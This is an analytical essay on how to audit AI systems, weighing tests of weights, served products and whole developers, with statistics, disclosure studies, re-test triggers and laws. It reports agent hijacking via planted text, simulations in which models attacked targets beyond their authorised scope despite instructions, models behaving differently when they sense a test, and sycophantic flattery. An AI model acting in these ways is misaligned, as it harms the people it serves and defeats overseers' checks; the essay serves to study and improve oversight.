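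The plan should also limit repeated attempts. With 400 requests, the whole interval is below 8% only if the auditor finds 22 or fewer harmful answers. A version whose true rate is exactly 8% has about a 3.5% chance of passing. If a developer submitted ten such versions, there would be roughly a 30% chance that at least one would pass. The auditor should therefore record every failed attempt and require a larger test after a failure.

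No list of tests can cover the behaviours that will still surprise everyone. Before OpenAI's April 2025 release, the only warning came from people who had used the model and felt something was wrong. A plan could give such testers the right to delay a release even when all the scores are good. It could also require the developer to release each update to a small share of users first, watch for complaints, and keep the previous version ready. In OpenAI's case, monitoring and rollback limited the damage to a few days. A hospital might want its own staff to try each update for a week before any patient depends on it.

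## The view that the result must concern the system users are served

On the served-system view, an audit result has to describe the whole product, including its instructions, filters and tools, because people come to harm through the whole product. The emergency fix to GPT-4o is one argument for this view, since a result about the weights would have missed it.

Tests of whole products can also find weaknesses that no single part has. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants text that gets an AI agent to follow their instructions.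 The combined attack worked about half the time. An auditor who sent 400 questions to the model alone could not have found it, because part of the weakness was in ordinary software.

### What can change around the same weights

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights or the precision at which a provider stores them. System-layer changes affect the software around the model, and surface-layer changes affect the product through which people use the model. The table lists the parts they place in the system and surface layers, with invented consequences for the hospital.

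| Part | What a change could do to the hospital's assistant |
|---|---|
| System prompt | A new instruction to be brief could remove warnings from answers about doses. |
| Safety classifiers | A looser threshold could let more harmful answers through. |
| Retrieval | The assistant could start consulting an outdated set of guidelines. |
| Tool access | A wrong answer could become a wrong booking. |
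| Routing | A different model could answer the same question. |
| Computing budget | The model could spend less time reasoning before it answers. |
| Tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model | A version that doesn't match the weights could garble the input. |
| Chatbot or API | The two could run different versions or filters under one name. |

GPT-5 shows how much routing can matter. When OpenAI launched it in August 2025, the single name ChatGPT users saw covered a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. A trained router chose between them for each request, based on factors such as the question's difficulty and whether the user had asked the model to think hard.

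Suppose the fast model gives harmful answers to 9% of the auditor's requests and the reasoning model to 1%. If the router sends a share w of the requests to the fast model, and that choice has nothing to do with which requests are risky, the rate for the product is

rate = w × 9% + (1 − w) × 1%

When each model receives half the requests, the rate is 5%. If the provider saves money by sending nine in ten requests to the fast model, the rate rises to 8.2% and exceeds the hospital's limit, even though neither model has changed.

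Two users can also get different behaviour at the same moment. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so that the company can make it refuse more for users flagged as potentially high risk. An auditor who sends 400 requests for help with something dangerous looks like a high-risk user, and may measure a stricter system than the one most people use. The auditor would need the provider to confirm how it had classified the test account.

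Some protections don't show up in a harmful-answer rate. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check requests and answers, and offline detection, which looks for abuse afterwards and disrupts it. If the company closes an account after its tenth suspicious request, an auditor with special permission to continue will count harmful answers that an ordinary attacker would not have received.

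The parts also depend on one another, so an auditor can't always test them separately and combine the results. Some classifiers read a model's internal representations (the numbers it computes from a text) instead of the text itself. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted such representations by about one degree. The classifiers' ability to rank unsafe cases above safe ones fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance, and 72% of the errors came with high confidence. The shifts were artificial, so the study doesn't show that real updates do the same damage, but it gives auditors a reason to retest an unchanged filter when the underlying model changes.

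### How far configuration can move a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games whose rules the player has to work out. A program called a harness passes each game to the model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, provides an unusually clean comparison because it gives results for one model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

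| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best score under the Standard harness. Under that harness, changing only the effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With reasoning retained and old moves condensed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

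OpenAI naturally prefers the higher scores, but its point fits the served-system view. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous skill, the Standard harness would have greatly understated what the products could do. That harness is still better for comparing companies, since every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, each labelled with its harness.

Readers often overlook which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but part of the apparent gap came from the change of harness.

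Providers also change a served system by accident. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults in its serving infrastructure that had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. An audit result from July would have been a poor guide to what some customers received in late August, even though it was correct for the model.

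Smaller effects could come from batching, in which providers group users' requests for processing. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) keeps the weights, prompts and decoding policy fixed and tests whether batching changes a refusal into an answer or the reverse. The concern is with requests that a model only narrowly refuses or answers. After further checks, the researchers narrowed a broader positive signal to a claim about a particular model. This gives auditors enough reason to record how a provider serves a model, but it doesn't establish that batching generally weakens refusals.

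Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which part of a served system caused a difference in behavior. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two serving routes for one model name through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" directive that was not in the logged system prompt. No refusals on the other route cited it. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the serving system may have added it.

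### What public documents let an outsider link

An auditor who accepts the served-system view needs to know whether a published safety result describes the system currently offered to users. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall reported on whether public information is enough to determine this. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve models from several developers (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

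Their scorecard has 29 questions for developers, worth up to 37 points, and four more for hosts. Topics include version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and whether a safety evaluation identifies the version tested. Abraham and Bucknall used only documents, terms of service and API responses that any customer could see, including archived pages from up to a year earlier. They fixed the scoring rules beforehand and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence. When every company scored zero on a question, they searched for a counterexample.

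One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores, but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. This gap matters most for judgement calls, such as whether a changelog describes a change in behaviour.

The companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. The totals are less informative than the scores on individual questions, because they add up very different things. Cohere came second on points and earned a slightly larger share of the points available to it than OpenAI did, yet its terms of use explicitly prohibit benchmarking.

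| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses version names or dates in its API | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety between successive versions | 6 |
| Documents a way to stay on a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Has terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1, in part |
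| Lets an outsider trace an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular model versions | 0 |

Most of these companies publish safety evaluations, but without a chain of custody, a checkable link from the tested item to the system now being served. The study measures disclosure, so a company could keep excellent internal records and still score zero. A zero therefore doesn't show that a company serves something other than what it tested.

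GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the study, but its documentation isn't tied to a specific snapshot. OpenAI published a 40-page system card with safety scores for systems it calls gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Customers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor who gets a different score from the dated snapshot can't tell whether the model has changed or the published scores came from another version. The usage policy applies to OpenAI's whole service, so the auditor also can't establish which edition of the policy governed the tested version.

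Anthropic received the only partial credit. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company evaluated the final released snapshot, whose identifier customers can request. For some dangerous capabilities, however, the card gives the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Customers must also trust that the identifier in an API response is accurate, because Anthropic gives them no way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match the ones it evaluated.

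Customers who use an alias may not notice when the model behind it changes, even if the provider changes it openly. DeepSeek has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its release notes record ten releases under that name over 19 months. Software that sent requests to deepseek-chat throughout that period would have used several successive models without any change to its code. Companies disclose even less about their chatbots. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot says which dated snapshot the chatbot is running.

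The system users are served also depends on the host. Azure OpenAI applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not. Hosts also retire models on different dates. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock planned to offer it for another 143 days. A hospital that buys through a host therefore needs a result for that host's configuration, or evidence that the differences don't matter.

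A second study, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviewed public documents from 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). It too found no complete chain of custody. The documents did not consistently name the evaluated version, show customers which version they were using, or explain which changes in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation. Both studies relied on public documentation, probably much of it the same, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent measurements would be.

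The ICML study also includes four small experiments on live systems:

- One looked at answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a simple count of refusals would miss.
- Another found differences between endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a model, for DeepSeek V3.
- A third compared behaviour across languages within a single deployment.
- The last repeated requests over 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness from the answers.

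Behaviour could vary in all these respects. The researchers caution that they can't attribute the variation to a particular cause. If two endpoints for DeepSeek V3 answer differently, the reason could be numerical precision, a hidden prompt, a filter or a different checkpoint, and an outsider sees only the answers. The researchers also can't say whether a given system falls outside the published evaluation, because no public record links the evaluation to a specific system. Technical identity checks may eventually provide part of that link.

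### When a change should lead to a new test

Laws and codes often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without giving a measurable definition of the term. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves beyond a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
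| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger covers the changes that a rule about weights or training compute leaves out. It would have required OpenAI to disclose that it had rewritten GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce flattery, even if every benchmark score had stayed the same. But this trigger works only if the provider knows it has changed something. Anthropic didn't intend its serving faults, so the drift trigger, which depends only on the system's answers, would have been more likely to detect them.

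The duties may be too light in some cases. GPT-4o's sycophantic update might have passed every capability and refusal test. It could then have set off only the drift trigger, and OpenAI would only have had to update its documentation. A better rule would require a new evaluation whenever drift affects a behaviour that the original audit covered.

Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviours should count and how large a shift must be to count. They expect providers to resist the costs, and they warn that companies could tune their models to the fixed tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or giving some to qualified outsiders in secret, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Outsiders also need permission to test. Six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read that way, so the paper proposes legal protection for people who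 test models in good faith for audits or research.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

A served system with so many changing parts may seem impossible to audit, since any report describes a combination that has since changed. Testing the weights at least produces a result about something that stays the same. An auditor also can't promise that later versions of the served system will behave the same way. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper, uses a proof and experiments to show that tests of a model's visible answers can't guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update.

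One answer is to choose a measurement that takes few resources and repeat it often. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper published by OpenAI, describes a way to do this for new models. The developer takes a representative sample of real conversations with the current model and cuts each one off just before one of the model's replies. The candidate model writes the next reply in an environment like the real product, and an automated audit checks for misbehaviour, including kinds that the old model did not show. The developer can use the results when deciding whether to release the model. After release, the developer runs the same measurements on real traffic and checks whether, for instance, known problems became more or less common as predicted.

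Using real conversations addresses two weaknesses of ordinary tests described in the paper. Testers often write prompts to provoke failures, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. But the simulation covers only one reply at a time, and it may miss harm that develops over a long exchange or depends on the state of the model's tools. Users may also ask a new model for different things. The simulation requires data that only the provider has, but the hospital could run a similar check on its own assistant with its own logs, which would include its system prompt and tools.

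For a fixed contract, the auditor can also spread the test over time, for example by sending eight new requests a week throughout a 50-week contract instead of 400 in March. If the average rate is 5%, its interval is still about ± 2.2 points. The result then refers to the system as served over the whole contract, including any updates and faults that occurred in the sampled weeks.

The weekly results also provide a rough alarm, triggered by three or more harmful answers out of eight. If the true rate is 5%, this will happen in only about 0.6% of weeks. If a fault raises the rate to 50%, it will happen in about 86% of weeks. A rise to 10% would trigger the alarm in only about 4% of weeks, so the auditor would need larger samples to catch it quickly. Even if the rate stays at 5%, there is a 25% chance of at least one false alarm during the contract, so an alarm should lead to a larger test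 before any cancellation.

Future systems that keep learning while people use them may be harder to audit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers a coding assistant of this kind. Its behaviour could drift between tests without anyone releasing an update, so retesting only after announced changes would be of little use. Regular sampling would still work, although each sample would come from a slightly different model.

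### Tests with the safeguards off

Some auditors deliberately test a system that no customer will get. Before Astra's public release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulations to examine whether the model would attack targets outside the permitted scope of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened, so it switched off the classifiers designed to block such activity.

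Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures do not measure how often such attacks would occur in the product OpenAI's customers use. That product has classifiers that the tested version lacked, and the institute warns that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, but these runs did not measure how often they succeed.

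At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that in its own test Sol, without production safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when facing a difficult or impossible task, while Astra had done so in none. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra did worse than Sol. The tests used different tasks, so both results can be correct, and neither measures how often Astra exceeds its instructions in general.

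I think a strict defender of the served-system view, who might dismiss AISI's result as a finding about a product that doesn't exist, would be going too far. A later AISI test shows why such findings are useful. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test in which the models tried to take over a simulated, well-defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The institute had again disabled the safeguards, and it states that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber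 testini beş saatte*.

Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences. People who defend networks have to plan for attackers who get past a model's safeguards or steal its weights, and AISI had already found a way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5. They therefore need results for the model without its safeguards. These results are not an upper limit on the model's performance, which AISI notes could improve with better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance.

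The hospital's question is different, and testing with the safeguards off isn't enough to answer it. The auditor could connect that test to the product by recording what the product's filter does with each answer the unprotected model gives. In the invented example, the filter would have blocked 15 of the 20 harmful answers, or 75%. With only 20 answers, the true share could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. To estimate it within about 6 points, the auditor would need about 200 harmful answers from the unprotected model. If 5% of requests produce a harmful answer, that would take about 4,000 requests.

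## The view that the developer, not the model, should be audited

Even a thorough audit of the hospital's assistant, including its filter, leaves out everything else the developer runs. Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI and his colleagues think auditors should look at all of it. In a January 2026 paper led by Brundage, they call the company as a whole the most important level of analysis. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and those organisations would gain business if companies adopted the proposal.

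The paper proposes that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harm that develops through people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against its policies, the law and good industry practice. Some of these risks lie outside any product. For example, whether someone can steal the weights depends on the company's data centres, networks and staff, which an auditor cannot assess by sending the assistant 400 requests.

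### Abstraction errors

The paper mainly argues that an auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still be wrong about the company as a whole. It defines an abstraction error as a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial or simplified object of study as enough to assess the whole, and it describes four forms of this error.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and taking it to represent the rest. Suppose the hospital's assistant, with its filter, gives harmful answers to 1.25% of risky requests. The developer also offers partners a preview build that has no filter and a rate of 20%. If the preview build receives a tenth of all such requests and the assistant the rest, an audit of the assistant alone would correctly report 1.25%, but the company's overall rate would be about 3.1%, and nearly two-thirds of the harmful answers would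 come from the unaudited preview build.

Configuration drift occurs when the set-up in use no longer matches the audited one, even though the checkpoint is the same. If the developer relaxes the assistant's filter so that it blocks only five of the 20 harmful answers instead of 15, the rate of harmful answers reaching users triples from 1.25% to 3.75%. The paper's other examples include new routing rules for some users or at certain times of day.

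The paper calls its third form non-compositional safety and security, meaning that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help with it as part of an agent that makes many tool calls over a long task. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a troubling model low.

Boundary mismatch is a security problem. A company may protect its public product well but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed, and stolen weights come without the product's filter. According to the paper, at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

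An auditor who repeatedly tests the served system has a fair chance of catching drift and unsafe combinations. The preview build and the stolen weights are stronger reasons to audit the company, because no test of the hospital's assistant would reveal them. To find such problems, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. Records of computing use can point to training runs the company has not mentioned. Interviews can show who approves a release, and under what pressure.

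### Four levels of assurance

Few auditors could examine all of this at once, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are very poor. The table adapts the paper's descriptions and example findings.

| Level | What the auditor can say about a system | What the auditor can say about the company | What the auditor could still miss |
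|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | "In three weeks of testing through the API, we found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks." | Only how the company applied its processes to this system | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | "We reproduced the company's own capability tests, and we tested the version it deploys." | "The company followed its release procedure for this deployment." | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
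| AAL-3, high | "We monitor this system continuously and would probably notice a material change." | "We can see all major training runs and deployments, and computing records show no undisclosed run above the agreed size." | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | "The developer has kept to the agreed limits on fine-tuning this model, even allowing for attempts to cheat." | "The company is not hiding even relatively small training runs or copies without safeguards." | Entirely new ways to evade checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

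An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues stress that these cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

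At AAL-1, an audit of the developer is still mostly an audit of one system. The auditor can make broad statements about the company only at AAL-3 and above. The January 2026 paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as then infeasible.

AAL-2 lies in between and depends on the auditor's sample being representative. Suppose a company has 40 internal systems, four of them poorly controlled, and the auditor examines ten chosen at random. The chance that all ten are well controlled is 30%, and it could be much higher if the company influences the choice. A finding that "the sampled systems were well controlled" therefore needs the same care as a finding about sampled checkpoints.

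### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to carry validity conditions, the assumptions that must stay true for the finding to hold. A certificate would specify, for instance, the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the model, along with the changes that require a new evaluation. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded pending the auditor's review. Certificates could also have time limits.

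Findings about a system and a company would go out of date at different times. If the developer replaces the hospital's March snapshot in May, the 5% result no longer applies to the system in use, but a finding that staff follow the release procedure can still hold. That finding would go out of date if, for example, the company let its product managers overrule the safety team.

The paper therefore proposes more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover the API's behaviour and settings. The company should also warn auditors of planned changes.

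This addresses outdated results more completely than a date on a report does, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has agreed which changes count as material.

### What Illinois and the White House ask auditors to examine

Illinois has turned part of this idea into law. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party for an audit every year. A developer qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

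The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of the developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section." The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations. That description would include incident reporting, for example, which the Act's wording would leave out of the audit because it is in another section.

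The audited section mainly requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally, so the audit covers some systems that customers never see. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Most of the harmful answers the hospital worries about would fall well below that threshold.

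The law covers individual models through a separate document, the transparency report. A large developer must publish one, with a summary of its risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The auditor checks that the developer met this duty, but the law doesn't explicitly require the auditor to repeat the tests. It also lets the developer's own framework define when a modification is substantial. However, the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, and an auditor who doubts a statement about that risk may have to test the model to check it.

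Illinois also bars financial interests between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it.

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers. Each company pledges to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, give an internal team the power to check those controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator,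 and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

The external auditor has to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The audit therefore covers the company's controls, and the standard is apparently the company's own intention. Suppose a developer sets its filter to block only the most obvious tenth of harmful answers. If the filter does so reliably, it is operating as intended, even though the hospital's patients are hardly any safer. An auditor could still criticise such a low target, but the quoted wording doesn't require it.

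The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their auditors and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break their public promises. Brundage and colleagues worry about that freedom and want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor.

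### Whether a sound process helps someone buying one version

The hospital could reasonably object that it needs to know about the assistant it is buying, and that a developer can follow a good process and still release a bad version. In April 2025, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI had run many checks on its GPT-4o update, and users would still have received a model that flattered them.

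Safety engineering in aerospace supports the objection. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of 58 documents on audits of how AI systems fit together, describes an aerospace rule that evidence should come from the same level as the requirement, so that engineers look for system-level faults with system-level tests. The paper uses the rule to criticize auditors who test only the model. The rule applies equally to an auditor who examines only the company, because a limit of 8% on the assistant's harmful answers is a system-level requirement.

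Brundage and colleagues would keep such tests. Models and systems are one of the three areas their lead auditor has to examine, and an audit may focus on a single system as long as the auditor relates the conclusions to the wider company. Even AAL-1 auditors run private tests and try to break the safeguards. They also expect separate assessments of how AI performs in particular high-risk settings, which would include a hospital.

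This answers the objection if the system results reach the buyer. But an audit report might conclude only that the company's models currently pose a low risk, and the public may see only a summary or a redacted copy. The hospital couldn't use that to work out how often the system gives harmful answers. It would need a separate finding that gives the version tested, its configuration and the result.

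Company-level evidence can also strengthen claims about versions that no outsider has tested. Suppose the developer sends 400 fresh requests to every new version and releases it only if 22 or fewer answers are harmful, the condition for a pass at the 8% limit. A version with a true rate of 12% would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts. If an auditor confirms that the developer applied this rule to every release, the hospital has good reason to believe that the September version's rate is below 12%. The auditor would also have to check that the developer didn't retry failed versions until one passed, and the inference covers only the kinds of request in the test. A good auditor of OpenAI might also have noticed the missing sycophancy test before anyone trained the GPT-4o update.

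### What a management-system certificate supports

Many companies already hold certificates for their management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines through which they run some part of their work. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets them for managing AI. A certification body examines the organisation against the standard and issues a certificate for a stated scope.

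Such certificates carry continuing duties. Brundage and colleagues cite information security, where certified organisations must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses when conditions change. But the certificate covers the organisation's processes, which limits what the hospital can conclude from it.

| Claim | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| The developer has rules for approving releases, and named people are responsible for them. | Yes, if releases are within its scope. |
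| The developer investigates failures and corrects their causes. | Yes, as far as the sampled records show. |
| Staff followed the rules for the September version. | Only if the auditors examined that release. |
| The September version gives harmful answers to at most 8% of requests. | No. Someone has to test that version. |
| Luna behaves like Sol. | No. Both models need tests, or other evidence that they are similar. |
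| The hospital is using the version that the developer approved. | No. That takes a chain of custody. |

A developer could hold a valid certificate and still release a version with a 10% rate if its own rules allowed up to 12%. The hospital should therefore ask for the release rules as well as the certificate, and check which parts of the developer the certificate covers. For example, a certificate for the division that runs the developer's data centres does not cover the team that trains the assistant.

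## How much checkpoints and training runs differ

If versions differ a lot, a sound release process is weak evidence about any particular one. In the worked example, s, the standard deviation of the harmful-answer rate across a training batch, was only assumed to be 2 percentage points. A much smaller value would strengthen the case for extending results, and a much larger one would make the strict view hard to avoid.

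The figure s can cover three kinds of difference. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run differ by a little extra training. Runs with different random seeds use the same data and settings, but start from different weights or process the data in a different order. A released version may differ from a pre-release version because the developer deliberately changed something in between. Researchers have measured the effects of extra training and of seeds mostly on small open models. The evidence on pre-release versions comes from a few incidents at frontier companies.

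### Neighbouring checkpoints

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) scored the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2, a family of open models in four sizes. The checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart. The researchers defined noise as the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. The table shows the noise for six benchmarks, by the number of weights in the model.

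| Benchmark | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday text continues) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
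| Minerva MATH 500 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |

Scores on the multiple-choice tests hardly changed. The smallest model's scores in mathematics and programming varied widely, probably in part because it solved few of the problems, and dividing by a small mean makes any change look large. Larger models' scores usually varied less, but on MMLU the 7-billion-parameter model varied more than the 1-billion-parameter one.

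A harmful-answer rate is also a small number, so it may vary more like the mathematics scores than like the HellaSwag scores. If the 5% rate varied by a tenth of its value between neighbouring checkpoints, s would be 0.5 percentage points and the auditor could almost ignore it. If it varied by half its value, s would be 2.5 points. None of these benchmarks measures refusals, so we can't tell from the study which figure is closer.

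An auditor who wants to measure this spread needs more than a handful of checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets from the 30 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model and compared each subset's standard deviation with that of the full set. On most benchmarks, estimates from five checkpoints were within 20% of the full set's standard deviation no more than about half the time. Estimates from 20 checkpoints were reliably that close on 34 of the 39 benchmarks.

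### Runs that differ only in their seed

Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models with 1 billion weights each. Ten differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more from checkpoint to checkpoint also tended to vary more from run to run (R² was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Developers can therefore identify an unreliable benchmark without extra runs. But the two spreads can differ in size even when they are highly correlated, so the auditor can't use the spread between neighbouring checkpoints as s for separate runs.

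van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied more runs of smaller models. They had ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the same collection of English text. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely stable across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, meaning that their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

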